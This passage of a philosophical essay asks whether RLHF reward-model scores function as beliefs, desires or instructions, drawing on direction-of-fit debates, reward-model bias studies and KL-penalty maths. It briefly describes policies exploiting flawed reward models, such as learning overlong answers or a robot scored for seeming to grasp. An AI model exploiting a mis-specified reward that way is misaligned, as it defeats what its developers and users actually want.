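Researchers have also looked inside reward models, mainly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into a reward model so that each score can be traced to a few of these features. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find features related to safety.

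These are features of answers, which suits the shop assistant's kind of content. But the absence of a feature for "what the rater wants" would be weak evidence in a standard reward model. The raters are the same anonymous crowd in every comparison, so representing them separately would not improve the model's predictions. A feature that did mean "raters like this" would also be hard to recognise, because it would be active on the same texts as one that meant "this is well written".

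Generative judges, which are language models that state a verdict instead of producing only a score, seem easier to interpret because their instructions are in words. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model a user's past ratings and reviews and asks it to act as that user, producing the rating and review the user would give a new item. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) instead describes asking a model for its own preference between two replies. The researchers still used these preferences as a forecast of human judgments, running each pair 50 times and comparing the proportions with those of human judges.

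The instruction affects what counts as a mistake. If a judge has to predict Ines's rating and she gives a different one, the judge was wrong. But if it has to say which answer is better, it could still be right even if she disagrees.

When language-model judges and people prefer different answers, they often still agree about what the answers are like. In one *JudgeProfile* (2026) case, all seven human judges found answer A warmer and answer B more direct, and every one of the 21 language models that took a side on either point agreed. Yet the models preferred A by 15 to 6, while the people preferred B by 4 to 3. This is weak evidence, because one vote decided the human majority and answer A was cut short in the source data, but larger comparisons suggest the same. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that on a forum for academics, people tended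 to prefer shorter, more informal comments, while GPT-5.1 tended to prefer longer, more formal ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that language-model judges prefer diverse citations, as people do, but more strongly. The judges detect the same features as people but weigh them differently, so from outside this looks roughly like a difference in taste.

### Love and freedom

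Scalar reward models, which output only a number, differ from each other in a similar way. Christian and colleagues studied this by having reward models score every token in their vocabulary (every word or piece of a word) as a complete answer to a question. In earlier work with this method, one prompt was to name the greatest thing ever in one word. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

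To test whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues ran 10 leading open reward models on 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used lists of words that experts had coded as relating to agency, such as "success" and "skills", or to communion, such as "love" and "friends". On prompts about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On prompts about the worst thing, the pattern was reversed. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or about four tenths of a standard deviation. The difference was one of emphasis, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, 3.67 to 2.33 on average, compared with 5 to 0 for the Gemma-based models.

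The language models showed the same split before anyone turned them into reward models. Christian and colleagues ranked 85,517 tokens by how much more likely Llama was than Gemma to name each one as the greatest thing ever, giving more weight to tokens that at least one model was likely to produce. "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama model for words like "families", but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, which used about 77,000 comparisons. In runs of different sizes, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the gap. Reward models built on a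 third language model, Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000. Another team's pair of Llama and Gemma models had a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly in part because that team used a training method designed to preserve more of the starting model.

### A bad forecast or a taste

The inherited bias could be a mistaken forecast. Comparisons between long chatbot answers contain little evidence about whether raters would put love above freedom, so a reward model has to rely on what its starting model supplies. Omar would do the same if he had never talked to Ines about music and went by what people generally like. If so, the gap should narrow with more data, as it does. Two models that rank "Love" and "Freedom" in opposite orders can't both match the same raters, so at least one must be wrong. Christian and colleagues' results don't show which, because they compare the models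 with each other and not with people's own answers to these questions.

The bias could also be the model's own taste. It was present before preference training, and it appears in what Gemma and Llama tend to answer when nobody has asked them about raters. The narrowing gap fits this reading too. Omar might bring home a jazz record because he likes jazz, and a few conversations with Ines would make that less likely without changing what he likes. The bias's persistence also fits, but a a forecaster who never received the relevant evidence would show the same persistence. The bias in the original language models doesn't settle the matter either, because a model trained to predict text may favour "Love" as a prediction of what people write.

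A person can have both a taste and a belief about someone else's taste. Suppose Omar wrongly believes that Ines would enjoy jazz because he enjoys it himself. His taste explains the mistake, but the belief is still about her. What he buys for himself would be evidence that he has the taste as well as the belief. A scalar reward model makes no comparable choices for itself, since every score it gives in training is evaluated against somebody else's choice.

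One test would be to build a rater-conditioned model on Gemma and give it longer and longer histories of users who prize independence. The error in a mistaken forecast should shrink as the model gets more evidence about each user. If the scores kept leaning towards communion by the same amount for every user, however long the history, a forecast would be a poor explanation of the remainder.

A second test would ask a generative judge built on the same language model which answer a given user would choose and which answer is better. Omar can say that Ines will want the *Tosca* and that he would take the jazz. The judge would be doing something comparable if it predicted users' choices accurately but still favoured communion in its own verdicts. If its verdicts changed whenever its predictions did, we would have no reason to credit it with preferences of its own as well as predictions.

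Sparse autoencoders could add evidence from inside the network. If researchers found a feature that raised the score of "Love", they could check whether its effect depended on the description of the user, and whether turning it down changed the judge's predictions, its verdicts or both. The lean toward "Love" might also be unaffected by information about users and absent from the judge's own verdicts. It would then be neither a prediction of what users prefer nor a preference of the judge's own.

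## Philosophers' tests for telling a belief from a desire

Suppose a reward model's scores imply that 65% of raters will prefer the Ramaphosa answer, and then nearly all of them pick "Jacob Zuma". The philosopher Michael Smith would look at what happens to the prediction. In a 1994 passage quoted by Sobel and Copp, he proposed that a belief that p tends to disappear when its owner has a perception that not-p, meaning that p is false. A desire that p tends to survive such a perception, and it disposes its owner to bring p about. If Omar believes there is milk in the fridge, he tends to stop believing it when he sees an empty shelf. If he wants there to be milk, he tends to keep wanting it and go to the shop.

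While developers are fitting a reward model, its scores behave like beliefs on this test. Each time a rater chooses "Jacob Zuma", the scores shift in its favour. If 90% of raters kept choosing it, the gap between the two scores would settle at about −2.2, which amounts to a prediction that 90% of raters will choose it.

Smith's test doesn't apply straightforwardly to a reward model, because it concerns a perception and a belief that belong to the same person. The rater's choice is not an input to the reward model and affects it only when the training algorithm changes the weights. Similarly, when an accountant finds a receipt and corrects the ledger, we wouldn't say that the ledger had seen the receipt. If anything has the tendency Smith describes, it is the network together with its training algorithm.

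A state that changes in response to evidence can still be a desire. Sobel and Copp describe Sue, a fair-weather fan of the 49ers, an American football team. She does want them to win, but only until they start losing. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, adds the case of preferences that adapt to circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen reported that Indian women typically rated their health as better than Indian men did, although they were no healthier. He suggested that the women knew they had less access to health care and had become content with less. On Law's reading, they stopped wanting good care because they saw that they would not get it. A score that changes to follow raters' choices could likewise, in principle, be a desire.

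### When developers freeze the model

Developers usually keep the reward model's weights fixed while they train the policy. Suppose raters read some of the policy's new answers during this training and dislike the ones with the highest scores. Developers record the raters' choices, but the scores stay the same despite this contrary evidence, as a desire would.

A printed forecast of a dry afternoon also persists when it starts raining, but nobody would conclude that the newspaper wants dry weather. Persistence is only part of what Smith requires of a desire. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, separates three elements in Smith's account: a tendency to disappear, a tendency to persist, and a power to dispose the owner to act. Smith assigns the first to belief and the other two to desire. Frost points out that Smith gives no reason why a state couldn't combine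 the first with the third. The printed forecast shows that the second can also occur without the other two.

Whether a frozen reward model can bring p about depends on what p is. If p is that raters would prefer this answer, training the policy does not make it true, because training changes what raters read and not what they like. If p is that the policy gives answers like this one, training does make it true, but the power to do so belongs to the learning algorithm that uses the scores. Someone could switch that algorithm off without changing any score. The frozen model is therefore like the printed forecast when it comes to the content it learned from raters' choices. When it comes to the content about the policy, it could at most be part of a larger system that has a desire.

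Dandekar and colleagues changed raters' preferences with a single video. They suggest alternating policy training with new rounds of video and comparison, and insist that the clips be representative of how the current policy behaves, since otherwise the developer would be manipulating the raters. A developer who picked misleading clips and kept showing them until the raters agreed with the reward model would be treating its scores as a standard for the raters to meet. The scores would then have world-to-mind fit, although the same content normally has mind-to-world fit.

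Someone who thinks the score is a belief might reply that freezing prevents it from changing but doesn't remove its disposition to change. Law considers a defence of this kind on Smith's behalf. Sugar is still soluble when it sits in water already saturated with sugar, and similarly, the frozen score would change if the developers resumed fitting. The analogy offers limited support, because sugar dissolves once it is in fresh water, while the score changes only if someone decides to run an algorithm on new data. With that much outside help, the claims in the newspaper can also change in the next edition.

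A better reply is that a network with fixed weights can still change its predictions. Sawada, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle*, trained a network to move a humanoid robot's arms in four patterns, then fixed its weights and had a person push the arms. The robot could still come to expect a different pattern, because the network kept its estimate of the current movement in separate variables that each push could change. A reward model that takes a user's past choices as input can do something similar. If Ines rejects a record the model expected her to like, her rejection becomes part of the input, and the model can score the next record lower without any change to its weights. Such a model could pass Smith's test for belief while frozen, and the network itself would receive the evidence. A standard reward model receives only a prompt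 and an answer, so once developers freeze it, it can't receive new evidence about raters.

### Whose mistake is it?

Anscombe herself distinguished the two lists by asking where the mistake lies. Mark Platts wrote that beliefs should be changed to fit the world, while the world, "crudely", should be changed to fit our desires, though he had doubts about the distinction. Frost thinks "crudely" hides a difficulty, since there is no moral sense in which the world should be changed to fit somebody's desire to commit murder out of curiosity. The claim that false beliefs should be changed to fit the world needs no such qualification.

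Freezing a reward model makes no difference on this test. The forecast of a dry afternoon is wrong once it rains, even if nobody corrects it, and a frozen model's score is wrong in the same way if it doesn't match what raters prefer.

How developers respond to such errors is evidence of whether they think the scores or the raters are at fault. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline training from human feedback, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online training, in which developers collect more comparisons during training. When developers collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers and refit the reward model to those comparisons, they correct the scores to match the raters.

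*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why old comparisons may not be enough. A reward model that is too simple to match people's judgements everywhere will match them best on the kind of answers it was fitted to. Suppose a model can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The early policy writes between 20 and 100 words, and raters prefer the longer answers, so the model learns that longer is better. The policy then learns to write 900 words, which is longer than raters would like. "Shorter is better" is now the better rule, but no number of comparisons between short answers would reveal this. The paper shows that even with unlimited data and training, the process may not arrive at the best policy.

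In both papers the standard of correctness is human preference. Developers also correct the policy whenever it gives an answer with a low score. This is consistent with that standard because they use the score to judge the policy only until someone asks the raters, whose preferences override it. Similarly, a cashier who charges something other than the price on the shop's list has made a mistake, but if the manager discovers a misprint, the list has to change.

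Developers who work offline don't ask raters for new comparisons during training, so a mistaken score from their reward model may keep steering the policy until training ends. Good comparisons are expensive and slow to collect, so not asking for more doesn't mean the developers think the raters are wrong.

It is an open question how much any of this tells us about the reward model's own state. In Anscombe's example, the way each man uses his list determines its direction of fit. If a score is the same kind of artefact, the developers' use of it determines its direction of fit. They use it as both a record and an instruction, but its role as a record takes precedence.

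Whether a state is a belief or a desire doesn't depend on how other people treat it. A parent can treat a child's wish for a third ice cream as a mistake to be corrected, and it remains a wish. Sobel and Copp think more generally that a state is subject to the norms for belief because it is a belief, and not the other way round, just as a killing is wrong because of non-moral facts about it. Suppose two companies receive identical copies of a reward model, and one plans to refit its copy every month while the other plans never to refit it. The copies are still identical on the day they arrive, so if reward models have beliefs or desires of their own, the two copies should have the same ones.

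Lloyd Humberstone tried to ground the norm in the person's own intentions. As Frost reports his theory, believing p partly consists in intending not to believe it if it is false, and wanting p partly consists in intending that p should come about, given that one wants it. Frost objects that people can have desires they disown and don't intend to fulfill, and that the theory is circular because it explains world-to-mind fit by intentions, which already have it. Applying the theory to a reward model raises a further problem, because the model has no intentions about its scores. Its developers intend the model not to predict choices that raters wouldn't make, and they intend the policy to write what scores well.

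### True, or to be made true

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, distinguishes belief from desire by whether a person treats something as true or as something to be made true, rather than by whether the attitude or the world is at fault when the two don't match. Suppose an engineer assumes, for the sake of argument, that a bridge can carry ten tonnes. If it can't, neither the assumption nor the bridge is at fault, because nobody required them to match. But the engineer still treats the assumption as true, not as something to be made true. Archer (2013), in *The Rational Significance of Desire*, makes the same objection to the fault test using pretence. A child who pretends that the floor is lava has made no mistake, although the pretence represents the floor as being a certain way.

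Velleman must then separate belief from assumption and fantasy, since all three involve treating something as true. He says they are regulated differently. We form a belief when the evidence indicates that it is true and keep it until the evidence indicates otherwise, but we keep an assumption for as long as it serves the argument or inquiry.

Velleman's distinction describes well what happens when developers freeze a reward model. During fitting, raters' choices regulate the scores. After that, the developers hold the scores fixed because they need something to train the policy against, and they proceed as if the scores were the raters' preferences. People use assumptions this way, as when an engineer stops measuring the wind and designs a roof for gusts of 40 metres per second. If the gusts turn out stronger, the figure was wrong, but it was never a wish for moderate wind. So the frozen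 score may no longer resemble a belief, but freezing it doesn't turn it into anything like a desire. The assumption is the developers', however, and we can't tell from the score alone whether the network treats anything as true.

Velleman also holds that someone can only desire what seems attainable and not yet attained. A person may wish that something impossible were so, but he doesn't count that as desire. (*Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) lists the principle that we can't desire what we already have among several "dogmas" about desire, and notes that some philosophers reject it.) A reward model gives an answer the same score whether the policy already produces it every time, occasionally produces it or could never produce it, so by Velleman's standard the score could at most be something like a wish.

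Even if a score meant "this answer is good", that would not make it a desire. Some philosophers hold that to want something is to judge it good, which would make an evaluative score a strong candidate. Velleman points out that young children want things long before they have the concept of something's being worth wanting. He accepts that wanting something can be described as "regarding it as good", but only if this means regarding it as to be brought about. A judgement that something is good is meant to get its value right, and he thinks a desire is not. If he is right, a score that evaluates answers correctly or incorrectly would be more like a judgement than a desire.

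### Objections to the tests

Sobel and Copp begin their argument against Smith with the perception that not-p, which is supposed to drive out the belief that p. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. In another example, Fred sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it won't rain. So the appearance that not-p isn't enough to drive out a belief. If the test instead required the person to believe that not-p, it would use the notion of belief to explain what a belief is.

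Reward models avoid this problem. A rater's choice is an entry in a data file, so we can describe it without mentioning belief. And because the loss formula counts every choice as correct, nothing in training corresponds to the driver who dismisses the puddle. But a speed indicator avoids the problem just as easily. The system that Lang and Forré proposed would discount choices based on false beliefs. It would be more like a believer than an ordinary reward model is, but it would do worse on Smith's test, because it would rightly keep its estimate despite some contrary choices.

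Sobel and Copp accept that beliefs and desires differ in what they do, but think they differ in many roles at once, including the part each plays in inference. On that view, the score's narrow role counts against it. Omar can combine his belief that Ines loves opera with the news that she has moved to Milan, and conclude that she will be pleased. The score of one answer doesn't combine with anything in this way. Other philosophers have tried to repair the idea of direction of fit. Gregory (2012), in *Changing Direction on Direction of Fit*, criticises both Smith's and Humberstone's analyses and defends a normative one.

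Law also argues against the normative version. He describes drawing two equal lines for his students and measuring them, then adding the arrowheads that make them look unequal (the Müller-Lyer illusion). He still believes they are equal, and he ought to. He concludes that beliefs ought to follow the evidence, that desires are subject to moral and prudential norms instead, and that a single state could be subject to both kinds of norm. In his example, someone offers you a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall. If you came to believe this, you would have an evidential reason to drop the belief and a financial reason to keep it.

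A developer can be in that position with a reward model, having evidence that a score is wrong but a financial reason to leave it alone. But Law's example doesn't quite give us a state with both directions of fit. The money is a reason to keep believing in pixies, but not to find any. World-to-mind fit would also require the world to change to match the belief. If the world did change, and the belief changed too, we would be back to the example in *Against representations with two directions of fit* where bananas are repeatedly put in and taken out.

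Hope may be a better example. *A State of Besire* (2021), which takes "besire" from "belief" and "desire", describes a novelist who has sold 20 copies and hopes for the Nobel Prize. According to the paper, this hope is groundless, as a belief would be, but it can also be fulfilled or dashed. It survives strong evidence against it and vanishes only when the committee announces another winner, whereas a belief would have given way sooner. A reward model's scores follow a different pattern. During fitting, they shift slightly with each human choice that contradicts them, like a person's degree of confidence. Once the model is frozen, its scores would stay the same even after evidence as conclusive as the committee's announcement.

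Frost wants to give up direction of fit altogether. In his view, Anscombe's story contrasts two kinds of mistake rather than two kinds of mental state. A mistake in judgement belongs to a belief, and a mistake in performance belongs to the shopper's action. This distinction suits reward models rather well. A score that wrongly predicts the raters' preferences is like a mistake in judgement, and a policy that writes "Jacob Zuma" has made something like a mistake in performance. Both can happen in the same training run even if nothing in it is a desire.

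### Desires that can be wrong

Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book *Explaining Our Actions*, that desires have correctness conditions, as beliefs do. If he is right, the fact that a reward model's scores can be incorrect doesn't show that they aren't desires. He thinks that to desire something is to represent it with some degree of pleasure built in. When Omar imagines eating a slice of cake, his brain responds with pleasure, which becomes part of how he represents the cake. On Carruthers's account, pleasure carries information about adaptive value, roughly how good something is for the organism, and this information can be wrong.

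Carruthers gives world-to-mind fit to intentions and urges rather than to desires. Desires contribute to a calculation of which option is best, and the world has to match the resulting intention. It also has to match the urge to move that comes with a desire, such as the pull of Omar's hand towards the cake, which leads to action unless he suppresses it.

Archer noticed a similar consequence. If a desire is correct only when its object is good, then a desire to kick a puppy is incorrect, and the desire, rather than the world, should change. By the fault test, desires would then have the same direction of fit as beliefs. Archer treats this as a reason to look for another account of fit, whereas Carruthers accepts that philosophers were wrong about desire.

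If Carruthers is right, neither mistakes nor a lack of consciousness would be evidence that a reward model's scores aren't desires. He counts the brain's response to signals of sugar and fat from the gut as pleasure that can be unconscious. But his account has other requirements that scores don't obviously meet. Pleasure carries information about what is good for the organism, whereas a reward model's scores carry information about what raters choose, and the model is no better off when the policy writes a good answer. Desires also help someone decide between options they are considering. Scores do something comparable in a program that drafts ten answers and sends the one with the highest score, but in ordinary policy training they come too late to help choose an answer. Even in that program, Carruthers would look for world-to-mind fit in the decision to send a draft, not in the scores.

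### Degrees of yielding

A robot built to shake hands could start with an expectation of how the handshake will go, with a single parameter setting how far it updates that expectation when the other person does something different. Its grip would be firm and forceful at a low update rate, while at a high rate it would let the other person guide its hand. The expectation seems to work as a demand when the rate is low and as a forecast when it is high, which suggests that direction of fit might come in degrees.

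Hashimoto, Tani and Kasahara (2026), in *Shall We Dance?*, built a robot that dances hand in hand with a person, and the formula behind it shows how this could work. Simplified to one dimension, the robot looks for the expectation μ that makes this sum as small as possible:

(a/2)(x − μ)² + (b/2)(μ − m)²

Here x is where the hand actually is, m is where the robot's own dance pattern would put it, and a and b are the weights on the two kinds of error. The best value for the hand's expected position is μ = (ax + bm)/(a + b). Suppose the pattern puts the hand at 0 and the partner has pulled it to 10 centimetres. With equal weights, the expected position is 5 centimetres. It is 1 if b is nine times a, and 9 if a is nine times b. An arm that moves towards the expected position will therefore pull back hard when b is nine times a, and hardly at all when a is nine times b.

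Sawada and colleagues measured this effect on their humanoid robot. A higher value of their parameter ties the robot more closely to its own pattern, whereas a higher update rate in the handshake robot does the opposite. They tried values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the person needed more force at higher values to move the arms into a different pattern. Above 0.1 the robot became difficult to redirect at all, and below 0.01 its movements became noisy. Changes of pattern that the robot had never learned took more force than familiar ones, and even at the most yielding setting only 24 of 30 attempts succeeded.

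Smith's account concerns what states tend to do, so on that account it is natural to call the robot's expectation more belief-like at one setting and more desire-like at another. The normative account gives this idea less support, because how hard an expectation is to change doesn't determine whether it is at fault when it doesn't match the world. Fred's certainty that it won't rain is still a belief, even though almost nothing would change it. The robot differs from Fred in having an arm, so the firmness of its expectation affects where its hand goes, whereas Fred's certainty doesn't affect the weather.

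Developers can also set how fast a reward model learns from new comparisons, or freeze it entirely. The robot's parameter divides a single mismatch between updating its expectation and moving the person's hand, so the less the expectation changes, the harder the arm pushes. But a reward model that learns more slowly puts no extra pressure on the raters who disagree with it. The pressure falls on the policy. With a frozen reward model, it is as if the robot stopped updating its expectation of one person's hand and pushed someone else's. Developers control the pressure on the policy separately, so they can train the policy hard while correcting the reward model often, or do neither.

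## How scores steer a policy, and whether that makes them instructions

Developers train a policy by repeating a cycle. The policy writes an answer, choosing each word at random according to its current probabilities, and the reward model scores the answer. A learning algorithm then makes answers that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely.

Suppose the policy can answer the question about South Africa's president in only two ways. Answer A names Ramaphosa and scores 1.0, and answer B, "Jacob Zuma", scores 0.4. At the start it gives each answer half the time, so the average score is 0.7. A scores 0.3 above the average and B scores 0.3 below it, so training makes A more likely. The average rises as A becomes more common, but A stays above it until the policy gives no other answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Algorithmic Bias of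 Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the policy that maximizes score alone always gives the top-scoring answer, however small its lead. If raters split 51% to 49% between two answers, a reward model that predicted the split perfectly would score the first slightly higher, and the policy that maximizes score would never give the second.

Developers prevent this with the penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual objective, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states the same one. The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

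average score − β × drift

Drift is the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the policy's answers. β (beta) sets how heavily drift is penalized. The table shows the trade-off in the example when β is 0.3.

| How often the policy gives A | Average score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 65% | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| 88% | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
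| 100% | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The total is highest at 88%. In general, the best policy follows the rule

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Here exp(1.0/0.3) is about 28 and exp(0.4/0.3) is about 3.8, so A ends up 7.4 times as likely as B.

Learning algorithms usually apply the penalty to each answer separately, which helps show why training settles at 88%. At that point, A is 1.76 times as likely as it was at the start, which subtracts 0.17 from its score. B is about a quarter as likely as it was, which adds 0.43 to its score. Both adjusted scores are now 0.83, so moving probability from one answer to the other gains nothing. If the policy overshot to 95%, the adjusted scores would be 0.81 for A and 1.09 for B, and training would bring A's probability back down.

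### A forecast of 65% and a push to 88%

The same gap of 0.6 predicts that 65% of raters will choose A and leads the policy to give A 88% of the time. The forecast depends only on the gap, but the policy's behaviour also depends on β and on how often the policy gave A to begin with. With β at 0.1, the policy would give A 99.8% of the time, and with β at 3, only 55%. With β at 0.3, a policy that started by giving A 10% of the time would end up giving it 45% of the time.

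Xiao and colleagues show that the policy's frequencies match the reward model's forecasts in general only if β is 1 and the starting policy makes every answer equally likely. A real starting policy is far from uniform. When they drew pairs of answers from a Llama model, it usually made one answer vastly more likely than the other, while the reward model's forecasts for the same pairs were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words and so shrinks with every word.

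Xiao and colleagues regard the mismatch as a bias, because a policy that exaggerates majority preferences can mislead anyone who uses it to learn what people like, such as a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. They replaced the drift penalty with a bonus for variety, which in theory makes the policy's frequencies equal the forecasts. In practice the new policy sometimes wrote gibberish, including a long run of the word "thank", because almost all possible strings of words are meaningless and the reward model had not learned to rule them out. A revised version, which kept the old penalty for strings that were improbable under the starting model, reduced the mismatch by about 29% for one language model and 41% for another, compared with ordinary training.

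For some questions, though, the policy should not match the forecast. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a language model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not state it in half of its answers. If 65% of raters know who the president is, a good policy names him every time. Matching makes more sense if a user asks for a drink and 65% of people prefer coffee to tea. The reward model gives a gap of 0.6 in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the gap how strongly to push the policy toward the preferred answer.

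The forecast and the push would coincide if we treated score/β as the real forecast. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β may help to correct a reward model whose scores are badly calibrated. Dividing the gap by 0.3 would correct the forecast if 88% of raters actually preferred A, but if 65% did, the original forecast was right and the division makes it wrong.

### The hen's food call

A score that makes the policy give an answer more often may or may not be an instruction. A wet floor makes people walk slowly without instructing them to, while a sign that reads "walk slowly" does instruct them. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains this kind of difference by function. A representation is directive if its function is to guide the mechanism that uses it to bring about whatever would satisfy the representation. A blueprint guides builders in this way. By a thing's function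 she means, roughly, what things of its kind have done that explains why more of them keep appearing. The eyeblink reflex has the function of keeping objects out of the eye, even though most blinks keep nothing out. A desire can also have the function of bringing about its own satisfaction, even if most desires fail.

Millikan explains descriptive content by what the consumer needs. If Omar believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet, the belief may lead him to look there when it rains. Looking there will keep him dry in the way it is supposed to only if an umbrella is there, and this condition gives the belief its content.

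Some signals meet both conditions. When a hen finds food, she calls, and her chicks come and eat. The call's function is to get them to the food, so it directs them to come. Coming helps them only if there is food, so the call also describes food as present. Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The description and the direction have different contents, so the call avoids the regress in which bananas are endlessly put into the basket and taken off the list.

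The call leads the chick straight to action, so she doesn't think it is simply a description and an order joined together. The chick does not learn that there is food, remember that it wants food and conclude that it should go. An animal needs more sophisticated equipment to store a fact that has no immediate use, or to represent a goal without yet knowing how to reach it. An animal that does either also needs some capacity for inference, to combine its facts and goals.

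In policy training, the reward model plays the hen's role and the learning algorithm plays the chicks'. Developers keep building reward models because policies trained on their scores give answers that people prefer, so guiding that training is plausibly one of the scores' functions. Scores of 1.0 for answer A and 0.4 for answer B would then direct the algorithm to make A more likely relative to B. Making A more likely serves the scores' purpose only if people do prefer A, so the scores would also describe A as preferred. The algorithm needs no inference to get from the description to the direction, because it puts the scores straight into a formula without combining them with a separate representation of a goal, such as pleasing raters.

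A chick can only respond to a hen's food call by coming, but a researcher can read the scores that train a policy just to find out what raters like. On Millikan's account, a representation has content only in relation to the job it does, so the scores might be pushmi-pullyu representations for the learning algorithm and ordinary descriptions for the researcher.

More strangely, the score's descriptive content may not be about raters at all. In the earlier example, a robot hand hovered in front of a ball and raters thought it was holding the ball. If developers want a robot that grasps, a high score for that clip serves their purpose only if the clip shows a good grasp. The clip doesn't, so the score is false by Millikan's standard, even though it correctly predicted the raters' choice and training would not change it. Anyone who thinks that training determines what a score is about will see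 this as a reason not to apply her account here. A defender of her account can reply that developers consulted the raters only because they wanted a robot that grasps.

Developers can also get the same policy without passing any scores to a learning algorithm. Using a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, developers train the policy directly on raters' comparisons, with β × log(new probability / starting probability) in place of a score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that this removes the separate stage of reward modelling. In the example, the policy would end up 7.4 times as likely to give A as B, and 0.3 × log 7.4 gives back the gap of 0.6. So steering a policy towards what raters prefer doesn't require anything like the hen's call. Scores may still be instructions when developers do use them, just as a recipe is a set of instructions even though a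 cook can learn the dish by tasting it.

### If every representation faces both ways

In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that Millikan's account makes every representation both descriptive and directive. On her account, a representation needs a consumer whose function is to respond to it in some way, and a condition that explains why the response has worked in the past. The condition gives the representation descriptive content and the response gives it directive content, so every representation has both. But Millikan thinks that people have purely descriptive beliefs and purely directive desires, which developed out of simpler signals that did both jobs. Artiga concludes that Millikan's account can't explain this separation, although the hope of explaining it was the main reason for calling simple signals directive.

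An obvious objection is that many representations don't prompt any particular response. Omar's belief about the umbrella might lead him to take it, lend it to Ines or infer that a friend has returned it. Artiga answers with the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails when a predator approaches. Suppose that when they hear the slap, some beavers hide and others run, attack, guard the burrow or stop to think. The slap could still mean that there is a predator, because the presence of a predator made all these responses useful. But we had to start from a definite set of responses to work that out, so Artiga thinks the slap directs the beavers to produce something from that set.

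If he is right, calling scores pushmi-pullyu representations says little about them, because the detective's list would be one too. Shea doubts that such a miscellaneous instruction could be part of a good explanation of how a system succeeds, so he would not count it as content. We can leave this dispute open for policy training, because the learning algorithm's response isn't miscellaneous. A higher score always counts in an answer's favour, and in that respect a score is more like the hen's call than like Omar's belief. The dispute matters more for the researcher, who might publish the scores, recruit different raters or forget about the scores altogether. If the scores count as an instruction to do one of these things, then almost any piece of information is an instruction.

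### Triggers and instructions

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, sets a stricter standard. The challenge comes from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asked what job a state must do in a system to count as a representation. He thought responding reliably was not enough, since the immune system responds to infections without representing them. Ward makes a similar point about states that cause behaviour. The heart's contractions reliably spread oxygen round the body, but it would be odd to say they tell the blood to do so. She calls such states triggers.

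For Ward, a state that shapes behaviour is a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash she has. The intention helps explain why she would get the ingredient in any of these circumstances. A trigger has one effect by one route, so a plain causal explanation is enough. Ward also requires that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. By this test, the parts of the brain that maintain balance don't represent throwing a ball, even though nobody could throw one without them.

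Scores meet the requirement about small changes, because raising A's score from 1.0 to 1.1 would raise its final frequency from 88% to 91%. Whether scores can work through different behaviours depends on how much of the training we consider. In a single update, the score goes into a formula that changes the weights. This is much like the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with spinning arms that open and close a valve through linked parts. Ward denies that the position of the arms represents an instruction to the valve, because it can move the valve in only one way.

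Over a whole training run, the same scores have more varied effects. They raise A's probability when the policy gives A half the time. When the policy has overshot to 95%, the probability falls under the same scores, but this correction comes from the penalty, so it can't be attributed to the scores alone. The scores would change quite different weights in two policies built on different language models, but both policies would name Ramaphosa more often.

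It is also debatable whether changes to different weights count as different behaviours. Ward admits that anyone can find variety by describing behaviour finely enough. For example, a heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and a nerve cell can release its chemical signal at many points on a muscle. She suggests two ways to limit this, and they give different answers here. If what counts as a different behaviour depends on the purpose of the explanation, an engineer who wants to know why two unlike networks came to give the same answer has reason to count the weight changes separately. If it depends on the consumer, there is probably only one behaviour, because the learning algorithm applies the same formula to every weight.

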